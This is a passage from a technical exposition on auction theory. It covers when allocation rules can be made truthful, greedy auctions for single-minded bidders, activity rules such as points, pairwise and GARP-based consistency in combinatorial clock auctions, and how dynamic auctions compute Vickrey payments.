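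| Negative cycle | No valuation fits the bids | No payments make the rule truthful |

Readers may confuse the "rationalizability" in Rochet's title, which is a property of allocation rules, with the rationalisability of the bids a bidder actually made.

The two tests also differ in size. A bidder's record holds a limited number of bids, but a designer has to consider every possible valuation, and there are usually infinitely many. Gui and colleagues shrink the network by using one point for each package instead of one for each valuation. The length of the arc from x to y is then the smallest difference v(y) − v(x) among all the valuations that win y. On bidder 1's Vickrey menu, for example, she gets the pair instead of A only if it is worth at least 7 more to her, so the arc from A to the pair has length 7, the difference in price. The smaller network is finite, but with many items it still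 has very many points and cycles.

### When comparing pairs is enough

Weak monotonicity is much easier to check than cyclic monotonicity, so theorists have looked for settings in which it is sufficient. It failed in the three-valuation example because so few valuations were possible. Suppose that a bidder might also value one unit at 54 and two units at 76. Whatever the rule assigns to her, it now violates weak monotonicity:

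- If she gets nothing, she values two units at 76 and goes without, while a bidder who values them at 75 gets them.
- If she gets one unit, she values it at 54, while a bidder who values it at 55 gets nothing.
- If she gets two units, the second is worth 22 to her, while a bidder to whom it is worth 25 gets only one.

Her valuation is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of 48, 34 and 18 percent. A set of valuations is convex if it contains every such average of its members. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that on any convex set of valuations, every deterministic, weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable. This can fail if the set has gaps. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend the three-valuation rule to all the averages of any two of the valuations, which form the sides of a triangle. The extended rule is still weakly monotone but not implementable.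 The valuation of 54 and 76 lies inside the triangle, so it is not in this set.

Bikhchandani and colleagues had proved the result for the sets of valuations that matter most in auctions. One theorem covers packages of different items when a bidder may have any valuation under which a package is worth at least as much as any package it contains. Another covers identical units when the value of each additional unit has an upper limit, including the case where each unit must be worth less than the one before. A designer who knows only that extra items never lower a package's value can therefore test a deterministic rule by comparing reports in pairs.

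This simplification does not extend to all lotteries. The supplement describes a rule for a buyer who values a first unit at v₁ and a second at v₂, both between 0 and 1. She gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both with probability v₂/3. The rule is weakly monotone, but no payments make it truthful. If such payments existed, her expected profit would rise with v₁ at a rate equal to the first probability and with v₂ at a rate equal to the second. An increase in v₂ would then have to affect the first probability as much as an increase in v₁ affects the second, but here the effects are 2/3 and zero. Bikhchandani and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation for practical auctions, which use chance only to break ties.

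Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, trace the problem to the infinite range of probabilities. With finitely many lotteries, weak monotonicity is still sufficient on a convex set. They also prove a converse. If valuations can vary in at least two independent directions and the set is not convex, even after adding its boundary points, then some weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes is not implementable. That rule may use lotteries and may sometimes select no outcome. The valuations for which items are substitutes form one such set. However, Rochet reports that Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy showed in 2021 that weak monotonicity does imply cyclic monotonicity for deterministic rules on this set.

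### A truthful auction that can choose the wrong winner

Finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is sure to finish in a manageable time as the auction grows. Lehmann and colleagues therefore studied a faster rule for "single-minded" bidders, who each want one package. Such a bidder places the same value on every package that contains the one she wants, and no value on any other. The researchers cite a report that bidders for timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand came close to this, since they typically wanted all the locations in one area.

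Their greedy rule ranks bids by the amount offered divided by the square root of the number of items requested. The auctioneer goes down the list and accepts each bid that doesn't overlap with one he has already accepted. Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for item A and bidder 2 offers 15 for items A, B and C. Bidder 1 scores 10 and bidder 2 scores 15/√3, or about 8.66, so bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 gets nothing.

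Bidder 1 pays her critical value, the lowest bid with which she would still have won, which is about 8.66. The Vickrey payment of 3 in the earlier auction was also a critical value, for the efficient rule. If her value is 10, her profit is about 1.34. No other bid would earn her more, since any bid above 8.66 wins A at the same price and any lower bid loses. Asking for A and B together would lower her score, so she would have to pay √2 × 8.66, or about 12.25, for a package worth 10 to her. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding more than 10√3, or about 17.32, and would then pay 17.32 for items she values at 15.

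Lehmann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of single-minded bidders. The greedy rule's essential property is that a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more or asks for fewer of the same items. Given this, the auction is truthful as long as each winner gets exactly the package she asked for and pays her critical value, and losers pay nothing. Saks and Yu's theorem would not have been enough here because single-minded valuations do not form a convex set. If one bidder wants only A and another wants only B, a bidder with the average of their valuations values each item on its own, so she is not single-minded.

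Vickrey payments would not make the greedy rule truthful, because the rule does not always choose the allocation with the highest total value. Without bidder 1, the others would get a total value of 15, and with her they get zero. She would therefore pay 15 for an item worth 10 to her, so she would do better to bid low and lose.

Changing the payments cannot make the greedy rule truthful once bidders want more than one package. Suppose bidder 1 still offers 10 for A, while bidder 2 wants either B alone or A and B together. If she values B at 1 and the pair at 14, her bid for the pair scores 14/√2, or about 9.90, which is below 10, so she gets only B. If she values B at 9 and the pair at 15, her bid for the pair scores about 10.61 and she gets both items. She gets A as well as B when A adds 6 to her value but not when it adds 13, which violates weak monotonicity. Lehmann and colleagues prove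 the same result for a version of the rule that ranks bids by the average offer per item.

Even with single-minded bidders, the greedy auction does not always choose the most valuable allocation. In the first example, both bidders told the truth, but the auction created a value of 10 when giving all three items to bidder 2 would have created 15. Lehmann and colleagues show that with k items, the best allocation is worth at most √k times as much as the greedy one. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio. This bound comes from how the rule ranks bids, because monotonicity ensures that suitable payments exist but does not make the allocation efficient. For example, a rule that always gives every item to bidder 1, whatever anyone reports, is also monotone, and it is truthful if she pays nothing.

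## Activity rules during the clock rounds

In the clock rounds, the auctioneer checks each bid as it arrives against the bidder's earlier bids and the prices at which she made them. If a bid fails, she must choose another package. If she refuses, the auctioneer can enter a default bid for her or bar her from bidding further. Harsha and colleagues call an activity rule strong if it accepts every bidding history that a straightforward bidder could produce and rejects all others. Most rules used in practice don't meet this standard, because they block some honest bids, admit some bids that no valuation explains, or, like point-based rules, do both.

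### Points rules and parking

The first activity rules for spectrum auctions limited bids by eligibility points. Before the auction, the auctioneer assigns points to each item. Regulators usually base the points on population or some other rough measure of value, so a New York licence might carry 100 points and a Washington licence 25. A bidder may not ask for a package with more points than the one she asked for in the round before. Hauser (2012), in *Activity Rules and Equilibria in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, gives an example in which item A carries 30 points and item B carries 20. A bidder who asks only for B in one round can't ask for A, or for both items, in any later round.

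A points rule stops bidders from sitting out the early rounds, because a bidder who asks for nothing at the start has no points to use later. But it doesn't require her to ask for the items she wants. Suppose licence A carries 100 points and each of ten rural licences carries 10. A bidder who wants only A asks for the ten rural licences, which cost 1 each and attract nobody else. Her rivals compete for A, and its price climbs from 20 to 50. Then she moves all 100 points to A and bids for it for the first time.

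Practitioners call this tactic parking. The rural licences are a cheap place to park, although she would have to buy them if the auction ended early. Hauser describes reducing that risk by parking on an item that is sure to attract other bidders at its current price. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs spectrum auctions in the United States, made cheap parking harder by setting points according to bandwidth multiplied by population. Licences of little value then carry few points, so a bidder has to commit more money to keep her eligibility. Harsha and colleagues think this prevents only the more extreme forms of the tactic.

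### Honest bids that a points rule blocks

A points rule can also forbid a truthful bid. Harsha and colleagues describe a bidder who values two units of A at 10 and one unit of B at 15. Between two rounds, the price of a unit of A rises from 2 to 3 and the price of B from 8 to 12.

| Prices of A and B | Profit from two units of A | Profit from one unit of B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 10 − 4 = 6 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
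| (3, 12) | 10 − 6 = 4 | 15 − 12 = 3 |

The bidder should bid for one unit of B in the earlier round and two units of A in the later round. An activity rule that gives every unit the same number of points forbids this because her demand rises from one unit to two.

Giving B twice as many points as A would permit this switch but could block another. Suppose that one unit of A is worth 6 to the same bidder and that she has no use for A and B together, which leaves her choices in the table unchanged. If prices had instead gone from (4.5, 14) to (6, 14), she would have asked for one unit of A, for a profit of 1.5, and then for B, for a profit of 1. This second switch is allowed only if B carries no more points than one unit of A, while the first requires B to carry at least as many as two units. No positive numbers meet both conditions, and the auctioneer has to set the points before knowing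 how prices will move.

Hauser argues that ordinary preferences can produce this problem. Ausubel and Baranov claimed more generally in 2014 that, whatever points the auctioneer chooses, the rule will block a straightforward bid for some valuation and some sequence of prices.

Volume discounts can cause trouble even when the items are identical. In another example from Harsha and colleagues, a bidder values one unit at 12 and two units at 15. One unit costs 5 in the first round and 8 in the second, while two units cost 9 and then 10. Her best choice in the first round is one unit, for a profit of 7 rather than 6. In the second round, it is two units, for a profit of 5 rather than 4.

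Counting units is harmless if a bidder's total demand never rises when prices do. Milgrom and Strulovici (2008), in *Substitute Goods, Auctions, and Equilibrium*, call this the law of aggregate demand. They show that it holds for bidders whose items are "strong substitutes", meaning that the items are substitutes even when each unit has its own price. The bidder who chooses between A and B does not meet this condition. If the price of one unit of A rises, she may drop both units and take B. Ausubel and Baranov (2020) accordingly judge points rules effective for identical goods and reasonably suited to substitutes, but both too strong and too weak in general.

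### The pairwise rule

In their clock-proxy design, Ausubel and colleagues proposed to constrain bidders by the preferences they had revealed instead of the size of their packages. The auctioneer compares each new bid, for x_t at prices p_t, with every earlier bid, for x_r at prices p_r, using the pairwise condition:

(p_t − p_r)·(x_t − x_r) ≤ 0

The new bid is rejected if it fails any one comparison. This rule is known in the literature as the WARP-based rule or RPAR. In the hundredth round it requires 99 comparisons, each a short sum.

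The rule admits the switch from B to two units of A because the prices changed by (1, 4) and the quantities by (2, −1), so the product is 2 − 4 = −2. A straightforward bidder with quasi-linear utility always satisfies the rule. The rule also works when the auctioneer prices whole packages, since it compares only the two packages' price increases. In the example with volume discounts, the price of two units rose by 1 and the price of one unit by 3, so the bidder may move from one unit to two.

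The bidder who parked on ten rural licences now bids for A, but the auctioneer rejects her bid because the price of A has risen by 30 since she parked and the price of the rural licences hasn't moved. To keep A available, she would have had to bid for it while it was still cheap.

The pairwise rule still permits parking on an item whose price climbs faster than the price of the item the bidder wants, so Harsha and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it precludes manipulations of this kind. Suppose that licences A and C both cost 20, and that a bidder who wants only A parks on C. If A rises to 30 and C to 45, she may switch to A, since C has risen by more. A truthful bidder who valued C at 10 more than A would have made the same two choices. This is riskier than parking under a points rule, because she has to guess in advance which price will climb faster, and if she guesses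 wrong she cannot return to A.

### Dead ends

The pairwise rule allows some bidding records that no valuation can explain, and a bidder with such a record can later reach a dead end, where her only legal bid is to drop out of the auction. The patent application *System and Method for Enhanced Clock Auctions and Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, which builds on one that Ausubel and Baranov filed in 2013, describes how this happens with three items over four rounds. The following prices produce the pattern.

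| Round | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | item 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 16 | item 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 17 | item 3 |
| 4 | 19 | 17 | 20 | ? |

The bids in the first three rounds all satisfy the activity rule, because each time the bidder switched items, the new item's price had risen less than that of each item she had bid on earlier, measured since the round of that earlier bid. When she switched from item 1 to item 2, the price of item 1 had risen by 2 and that of item 2 by 1. When she switched to item 3, its price had risen by 1 since round 2, compared with 2 for item 2, and by 7 since round 1, compared with 8 for item 1.

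In round 4, she can't ask for any of the items:

- Item 1 has risen by 7 since round 2, when she chose item 2, which has risen by 6.
- Item 2 has risen by 4 since round 3, when she chose item 3, which has risen by 3.
- Item 3 has risen by 10 since round 1, when she chose item 1, which has risen by 9.

Larger packages also fail the pairwise rule. Every price has gone up since every earlier round, so adding an item to a package makes the increase in its total price larger. The bidder has to drop out, even if she would pay 17 for item 2 or 20 for item 3, and the seller loses a competing bidder. The patent application suggests that this may be a "fatal flaw" of the rule.

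Her mistake came in round 3. In round 1, all the items cost the same and she chose item 1, so item 1 is worth at least as much to her as item 3. In round 2, she chose item 2 when it was only 1 cheaper than item 1, so item 1 is worth at most 1 more than item 2. In round 3, she chose item 3 although it cost 4 more than item 2, so item 3 is worth at least 4 more than item 2. Rounds 2 and 3 together imply that item 3 is worth at least 3 more than item 1, which contradicts round 1. A straightforward bidder could not have made these choices, but a bidder who was revising her estimates from round to round might have, and she received no warning under the pairwise rule.

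Ausubel and Baranov (2014) point out that a bidder who has bid for something in every round can reach a dead end only if her earlier bids already contain a contradiction of this kind. A stricter rule prevents dead ends by rejecting the bid that would lead to one. They suggest that earlier designers overlooked stricter rules because the pairwise rule already looked severe and seemed likely to trap bidders.

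### The full-consistency rule

Under the full-consistency rule, also called the quasi-linear GARP-based rule, a bidder may make a new bid only if some quasi-linear utility function rationalises all her bids, including the new one. Harsha and colleagues proved in 2009 that this rule is strong for quasi-linear bidders. The later patent application nevertheless states that nobody had thought of applying GARP to an auction.

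The auctioneer doesn't have to start from scratch in every round. Since the earlier bids have already passed, any negative cycle in the bidding graph must run through the new bid. When the bidder asks for x_t at prices p_t, he therefore takes each earlier package x_s and computes

(shortest path from x_s to x_t, using the earlier bids) + p_t·(x_s − x_t)

The path gives the maximum amount by which x_t can exceed x_s in value, given the bidder's earlier choices. The new bid implies a minimum for this amount, which is the current price of x_t minus that of x_s. A negative sum means that the minimum exceeds the maximum. The auctioneer rejects the bid if this happens for any earlier package x_s.

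In round 3 of the example, the new package is item 3. The direct arc from item 2 to item 3 has length 16 − 11 = 5, but the path through item 1 has length 1 + 0 = 1, where 1 is the arc from item 2 to item 1 and 0 is the arc from item 1 to item 3. So item 3 can be worth at most 1 more than item 2. At current prices, item 3 costs 17 − 13 = 4 more, and 1 − 4 = −3, so the auctioneer rejects the bid.

The patent application includes a linear program that measures the size of such a violation. It finds the smallest amount by which the auctioneer would have to loosen the inequalities from the latest bid for some valuation to satisfy them all. Here the amount is 3. The bid would have passed if item 3 had cost 14 or less instead of 17.

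The bidder can still ask for item 2 in round 3. If she does, she can ask for it again in round 4 at a price of 17. The pairwise rule would have left her with nothing in that round.

More generally, the full-consistency rule always leaves a bidder with a legal bid. Suppose she has asked for something in every round and her record is rationalisable, meaning that some valuation explains all her choices. If we add the same large amount to the value of every package except the empty one, the new valuation explains them too. Each package she chose is still at least as profitable as the other non-empty packages at that round's prices, and it compares better with the empty one than before. If the amount is large enough, at least one package is profitable at the new prices, whatever they are. The most profitable package is then a legal bid, since the same valuation explains it and all her earlier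 choices.

### Why no other rule does the same

Ausubel and Baranov proved in 2020 that the GARP-based rule is "essentially the unique rule" that enforces the law of demand, lets bidders bid straightforwardly, and never produces dead ends. The quasi-linear version assumes that money has the same value to the bidder throughout and that all her straightforward bids come from a single valuation. Under these assumptions, the law of demand is the pairwise condition applied to every pair of bids.

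The full-consistency rule has all three properties. It enforces the pairwise condition because switching from one package to another and back is a cycle. It accepts every straightforward bid by definition, and it leaves every active bidder at least one package to bid on. This does not yet rule out the alternatives.

Any rule that permits straightforward bidding must accept every record that the full-consistency rule accepts. Each of those records is rationalisable, meaning that some valuation explains it. If a rule rejected one, it would stop a bidder with that valuation even though she was bidding straightforwardly.

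A rule that accepted more than that would have to admit some record whose bidding graph has a negative cycle. The danger is easiest to see when the auctioneer can price every package separately. The arcs in the cycle are price differences from the rounds in which the bidder bid, and they add up to less than zero. At any new set of prices, the differences between the same packages add up to zero, because the cycle ends where it began. The auctioneer can therefore choose new prices at which every difference is larger than it was before.

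This is how the example works. The cycle runs from item 1 to item 3, then to item 2 and back to item 1.

| Step in the cycle | Difference in price when she chose | Difference in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 to item 3 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 20 − 19 = 1 |
| Item 3 to item 2 | 13 − 17 = −4 | 17 − 20 = −3 |
| Item 2 to item 1 | 12 − 11 = 1 | 19 − 17 = 2 |
| Total | −3 | 0 |

Every package in the cycle has become more expensive relative to the one before it, so the law of demand forbids her to ask for it. If the auctioneer raises the prices of all packages outside the cycle by still more, the law forbids those too, and she has to drop out. A rule that enforces the law of demand and avoids dead ends at all prices must therefore reject the record in the first place.

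The last step needs more care when only single items have prices, because the auctioneer then can't change the price of one package without affecting others. The earlier record of bids for (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2) is consistent for each pair of bids but not for all three together. No matter how prices rise in the next round, the pairwise rule still lets that bidder ask for one unit of at least one of the two items, so her inconsistent record doesn't immediately leave her without an allowed bid.

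### With and without quasi-linear utility

An auctioneer could also apply GARP in its original form, which doesn't assume quasi-linear utility. Ausubel and Baranov reported in 2014 that this version, like the quasi-linear one, always permits truthful bidding and never produces dead ends, but they considered it too weak for practical use.

Suppose a bidder asks for one unit at a price of 3 and later for three units at a price of 8 each. Three units would have cost 9 at the earlier price. If she has a budget, she may not have been able to afford them, so her first bid doesn't reveal whether she prefers one unit to three. Her later bid reveals that she prefers three, and the two bids are consistent with GARP. The later bid violates the quasi-linear version, which requires the change in price times the change in quantity to be at most zero, because (8 − 3) × (3 − 1) = 10.

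Without the quasi-linear assumption, a bidder could ask for little while prices were low and more once they were high, which even a points rule would prevent. Ausubel and Baranov therefore expected that auctioneers would require consistency with both GARP and quasi-linear utility. Under the quasi-linear assumption, however, a truthful bidder with a spending limit may fail the test.

### Rules that combine points and revealed preference

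Auctioneers were slow to replace eligibility points with revealed preference, which the original CCA proposal had recommended. The early CCAs used points, and so did later ones in Britain and Slovakia. In *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Ausubel and Cramton (2011) proposed a compromise for the clock rounds. A bidder could bid on any package within her eligibility points, which served as a "safe harbor", but a bid on a package with more points would have to satisfy a simplified revealed-preference constraint relative to her earlier bids.

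This arrangement helps with both problems that honest bidders face. The bidder who wants to switch from one unit of B to two units of A may do so, even if the bid exceeds her points, because it satisfies revealed preference. If the three items in the dead-end example have equal points, the bidder who asked for item 3 in round 3 may ask for any one of them in round 4.

But the safe harbour also makes parking possible again. Ten rural licences with 10 points each still have as many points in total as licence A, so a bidder can switch from them to A however much A's price has risen. According to the patent application, rules that apply only some of the revealed-preference constraints give bidders too little reason to bid straightforwardly. Governments that adopt a hybrid rule therefore accept some concealment in exchange for flexibility. By 2014, Ireland, Australia and Canada had all used rules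 that combined points with the pairwise condition.

### Can bidders understand the rules?

A points rule is easy to follow because a bidder knows how many points she has and can easily see which packages she may still ask for. Under the full-consistency rule, whether she may ask for a package can depend on a chain of bids she made many rounds apart. Harsha and colleagues list the mental burden on bidders among the reasons an auctioneer might prefer a looser rule, and warn that a bidder may not realise what her bids commit her to. They argue that a rule can't help the auctioneer discover prices and demand unless it is transparent enough to guide bidders.

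The proposed remedy is software that identifies the constraints a bid would violate and suggests other bids that would pass. In the example, it could tell the bidder that her bid for item 3 conflicts with her choices in rounds 1 and 2, and that she can still bid for item 2. This would reveal nothing confidential, because the test uses only her own bids and the announced prices. She could also run the test herself before bidding, or try possible future prices to see which packages a bid would prevent her from bidding for later.

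In some auctions, a simpler rule has the same effect. Harsha and colleagues cite an ascending auction by Mishra and Parkes in which each bidder reports all the packages that are tied for her highest profit. Because of how prices rise in that auction, the auctioneer only has to check that no bidder ever removes a package from her list.

A points rule is simple to check, but Hauser argues that it complicates bidding because a bidder who asks for her best package may lose points that she needs later. She has to predict how prices will move and decide whether to bid for a different package now to keep her points. By contrast, a bidder with fixed values and no spending limit can ignore the full-consistency rule, because it will never reject a bid for her most profitable package. A bidder who is still working out what the licences are worth has no such guarantee, even though she has the most need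 to know in advance which bids the rule will allow.

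## How consistency and Vickrey payments together support truthful bidding

The full-consistency rule compares a bidder's bids only with one another, so it accepts false bids as long as they all fit the same valuation. A bidder who values item A at 8 can bid throughout as if it were worth 12, or 3. Whether she gains from this depends on what the auctioneer charges her at the end.

### The same bids under two payment rules

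Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical units at a rising price per unit. Bidder 1 values one unit at 10 and two at 18, and bidder 2 values one unit at 6. If bidder 1 bids truthfully, she asks for two units and wins both when bidder 2 drops out at a price of 6. If she instead asks for one unit from the start, demand equals supply immediately and each bidder wins a unit at a price of zero. Both of bidder 1's possible bidding records are rationalisable, since a bidder with no use for a second unit would also have asked for only one.

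| Bidder 1's bids | She wins | Cost at final clock price | Profit | Vickrey payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Two units | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| As if a second unit were worthless | One unit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If winners pay what they bid (in clock rounds, the final price of the package they asked for), bidder 1 gains 4 by understating her demand, and total value falls from 18 to 16. Ausubel notes in *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities* that this incentive grows with a bidder's share of the market. No activity rule can remove it without blocking an honest bidder who wants only one unit. Under Vickrey payments, bidder 1 pays 6 for both units, which is the value bidder 2 loses, and understating her demand lowers her payoff by 2.

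### From a record of bids to a report

The general argument treats a record of bids as a report to a sealed Vickrey auction.

1. The activity rule admits only rationalisable records. However a bidder deviates, some valuation w therefore explains her bids.
2. Her rivals bid truthfully, so their bids reflect their real valuations.
3. The auction ends with the allocation that is efficient for w and her rivals' valuations, and the auctioneer charges the matching Vickrey payments. She gets the same package at the same price as if she had reported w in a sealed Vickrey auction.
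4. In a sealed Vickrey auction, no report earns her more than the true one, so neither does any way of bidding over the rounds.

This argument doesn't depend on the rivals' valuations or on the bidder's beliefs about them, so truthful bidding is an ex post equilibrium. The argument doesn't apply to a CCA whose winners pay core prices, because step 3 requires exact Vickrey payments.

Step 1 requires a rule that allows only straightforward bidding, but the rule must also let bidders bid truthfully. A strong activity rule does both, because it allows all straightforward bidding and nothing else. Harsha and colleagues define strength relative to a class of utility functions, so a rule that is strong for quasi-linear bidders may not be strong for bidders with budgets.

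The payments contribute more to truthful bidding than the four steps suggest. As in a sealed Vickrey auction, a bidder's own bids affect her profit only through the allocation, and truthful bidding already leads to the best allocation for her. Inconsistent bids would therefore earn her no more than truthful ones, provided that the auction still ended and the auctioneer charged the right amounts. Ausubel shows that truthful bidding can be an equilibrium without any consistency rule when goods are divisible, in a model where every bidder suffers an unlimited loss if bidding never settles.

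Mishra and Parkes (2005), in *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations*, require consistency. In their auction, it guarantees that bidding ends, that every bidder gets a package she asked for, and that no other allocation would bring the seller more at the final prices. A bidder who could bid up the prices of packages and then deny wanting them might prevent this outcome.

### Rivals who react

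Step 2 assumes that the rivals are truthful, but an activity rule can't ensure that, or even stop a rival from choosing which lie to tell after seeing how others bid. In the earlier example, bidder 3 threatened to bid up to 20 for both items if bidder 1 bid in the first round, so bidder 1 did better by sitting that round out. Under the full-consistency rule, a bidder who asks for nothing in the first round can't ask for A once its price has risen, so bidder 1 can't avoid the threat by waiting.

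Truthful bidding is still not a dominant strategy, even under the strictest rule that truthful bidders can always satisfy, because that rule does not exclude every threat. Suppose bidder 3 will bid up to 20 for the pair if bidder 1 asks for A alone in the first round, but will drop out if bidder 1 asks for both items. Both responses are rationalisable, since the first fits a high value for the pair and the second fits a low one. Bidder 1 wants only A, but she does better by asking for both items first and giving up B when its price rises. Her bids are also rationalisable, because they fit a small extra value for B.

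*Connected Price Dynamics with Revealed Preferences and Auctioneer's Discretion* (Matsushima, 2015) nevertheless describes truthful bidding as dominant in auctions of this kind. Its conclusion differs because its model assumes that each bidder picks one valuation and follows it throughout. This excludes plans like bidder 3's, which the activity rule would allow.

The equilibrium can be stronger than the four steps imply. In Ausubel's auction, truthful bidding remains each bidder's best strategy after any history, even if someone has already deviated, as long as the others bid truthfully from then on.

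### What one path of item prices leaves out

Step 3 assumes that the bids determine both the allocation and the payments. Many valuations may fit a bidder's record, but they must all lead to the same outcome. Rounds in which the auctioneer quotes one price per item often provide too little information to ensure this.

Baranov (2018), in *An Efficient Ascending Auction for Private Valuations*, gives the example of a bidder who values one unit at 20, two at 25 and three at 40. As the price per unit rises, she asks for three units until it reaches 10 and then for one, but never for two. Suppose three units are for sale and a rival values a single unit at 18. The best allocation gives her two units and him one, for a total value of 43. But her bids imply only that a second unit adds between 0 and 10 to her value, and if it added less than 2, she should get all three. The rival's Vickrey payment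 is the value that the third unit would have added for her. This is 15, but to the auctioneer it could be anything from 10 to 18.

Item prices can fail to reveal enough to compute Vickrey payments, even when the items are substitutes. In an example from Mishra and Parkes, bidder 1 values A at 8, B at 9 and the pair at 12, while bidder 2 values them at 6, 8 and 14. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. At prices that support this allocation, A must cost at least 6, or bidder 2 would want A as well as B. To compute bidder 2's payment, the auctioneer also has to know how much bidder 1 would gain from having B as well as A. But bidder 1 asks for both only if A costs 3 or less, because adding A to B raises her value by only 3.

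Mishra and Parkes prove that an auctioneer can compute Vickrey payments from the final prices and allocation only if those prices would clear the market both with all bidders present and with any one bidder removed. They call these universal competitive equilibrium prices. In this example, no set of item prices has that property, so the auctioneer needs several price paths, more elaborate prices or extra questions.

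### Auctions that collect the missing information

When units are identical and each is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, an auction with a single rising price can produce Vickrey payments if winners don't all pay the final price. *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) proposes an auction in which a bidder "clinches" a unit when her rivals' demand has fallen so far that she is certain to win it, and she pays the price at that moment. Suppose five units are for sale and she wants three. Her rivals' demand falls from five to four at a price of 65, to three at 75 and to two at 85. She pays 65 + 75 + 85 = 225, compared with 255 if she paid the final price of 85 for each unit. Each price is the value of a unit to the rival who gave it up, so the total is her Vickrey payment.

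When an auction sells different items, a rival may ask for more of one item when another becomes too expensive, so Ausubel's later design takes back units as well as crediting them. In one example, the price of A rises from 5 to 6 and bidder 3 replaces a unit of A with a unit of B. The auctioneer then credits each of the other two bidders with a unit of A at 6 and takes back a unit of B from each at its current price of 7. By the end, bidder 1 pays 34 for four units of A and two of B, which would cost 44 at the final prices.

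If a bidder's rivals bid truthfully, the sum of these credits and debits depends only on the starting and ending prices, so she gains nothing by changing the path prices take between them. Her total equals her Vickrey payment if the opening prices would clear the market without her. The opening prices in the example do this for all three bidders, but usually no single set of prices does. Ausubel therefore adds parallel auctions, each leaving out one bidder's demand, to find the right starting prices for her payment. If the items are indivisible, the design also requires them to be substitutes.

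Gul and Stacchetti concluded in 2000 that no dynamic auction could reach the Vickrey outcome for all such valuations. Their proof covers only auctions with a single rising path of item prices, a restriction that Ausubel considers unwarranted. Parallel paths avoid this restriction but have a practical drawback. Mishra and Parkes point out that a bidder has no incentive to take part in a path that serves only to compute somebody else's payment.

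De Vries, Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects*, design an auction that follows a single price path but quotes each bidder her own price for every package. In each round, the auctioneer looks for a smallest group of bidders he can't satisfy together and raises their prices. The auction reaches the Vickrey outcome under a submodularity condition, which means roughly that a bidder adds less to the total value when more rivals are present. They also show that an auction whose winners pay the final prices on a single path can't reach the Vickrey outcome in general. With two items and at least three bidders, if the items aren't substitutes for one bidder, such an auction fails for some valuations of the others.

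Mishra and Parkes avoid this limit by giving winners a discount from the final prices. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 3, bidder 2 values B at 6, and bidder 3 values B at 2 and the pair at 4. Bidding ends with A priced at 2 for bidder 1 and B at 4 for bidder 2, while bidder 3 faces prices of 2 for B and 4 for the pair. The seller would collect 2 + 4 = 6. If either winner were removed, the seller could collect at most 4 at these prices. Each winner's discount is this drop in revenue, 6 − 4 = 2, so bidder 1 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays 2.

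At universal competitive equilibrium prices, every other bidder makes the same profit whether or not the auctioneer removes a given winner, because she gets one of her most profitable packages either way. Any change in the value of her package therefore equals the change in its price, so the auctioneer can calculate the Vickrey payments using prices, which he knows, in place of values.

The discounts make truthful bidding an ex post equilibrium when bidders have private, quasi-linear valuations and extra items never make a package less valuable. The drawback is the large number of prices, although the auctioneer only has to quote explicit prices for packages that attract bids.

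Baranov returns to a single path of item prices and has the auctioneer ask bidders questions along the way. When the bidder in his example drops from three units to one, the auctioneer asks how much a second unit would add to her value. She answers 5, which makes the rival's payment 15. Under the activity rule, her answer cannot exceed 10, because if she valued the second unit at more than that, she would have asked for two units at a price of 10.

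### When the auctioneer can stop

Matsushima asks which price procedures reach the Vickrey outcome in general. The auctioneer may raise or lower prices and may quote each bidder her own price for every package. Each bidder reports all her most profitable packages at the quoted prices, and her reports must all be consistent with a single valuation. Prices must also be "connected", meaning they move without jumps, except that they may jump back to prices the auctioneer has already quoted. If a bidder switches between packages as prices move smoothly, she is indifferent between them when she switches. The auctioneer can therefore work out the exact difference in value between any two packages she has reported.

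For packages she has never reported, he knows only an upper limit. Matsushima builds a "representative" valuation that keeps the known differences and gives every unreported package the highest value that her record allows. A connected procedure always reaches the Vickrey outcome exactly when, at every possible ending, the bidders have reported all the packages in

- some allocation that is efficient for the representative valuations, and
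- for each bidder, some allocation that is efficient for them when she is absent.

If the reported packages are best even when every alternative has its highest possible value, they are also best under the true valuations.

This test can allow a very short auction. Suppose that bidder 1 values A at 150, B at 1 and the pair at 250, and that bidder 2's values are the same with A and B exchanged. The auctioneer knows that each bidder values the pair at 100 more than her favourite item, but not how much she values that item. He opens at 100 for each item and 200 for the pair. Each bidder reports a tie between her favourite item and the pair, since either would earn her 50. These reports cover the best allocation for the two together and for each alone, so the auction ends at once, without revealing whether bidder 1 values A at 150 or 1,000. Each bidder wins her favourite item and pays 200 − 100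 = 100.

Bidders can check from the record of prices and reports that the auction met the test, so they don't need to know in advance how the auctioneer will choose prices. The result relies on prices that move continuously. In real clock rounds, prices move in steps, so the auctioneer may have to accept an approximate Vickrey outcome and weaker incentives for truthful bidding.

### Rounds that no longer matter to the bidder

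An ex post equilibrium guarantees only that a bidder can't gain by deviating, and in some rounds deviating can't hurt her either. In an example from Baranov, bidder 1 values A at 3 and bidder 2 values B at 10. Bidder 3 values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 1. Both prices rise to 3, where bidder 1 drops out. The price of B then rises to 5, where bidder 3 drops out. The auctioneer now knows that A should go to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, but he raises the price of B to 7 because he still has to find out what the others could achieve without bidder 1. Bidder 1 ends up paying 1 and bidder 2 pays 5.

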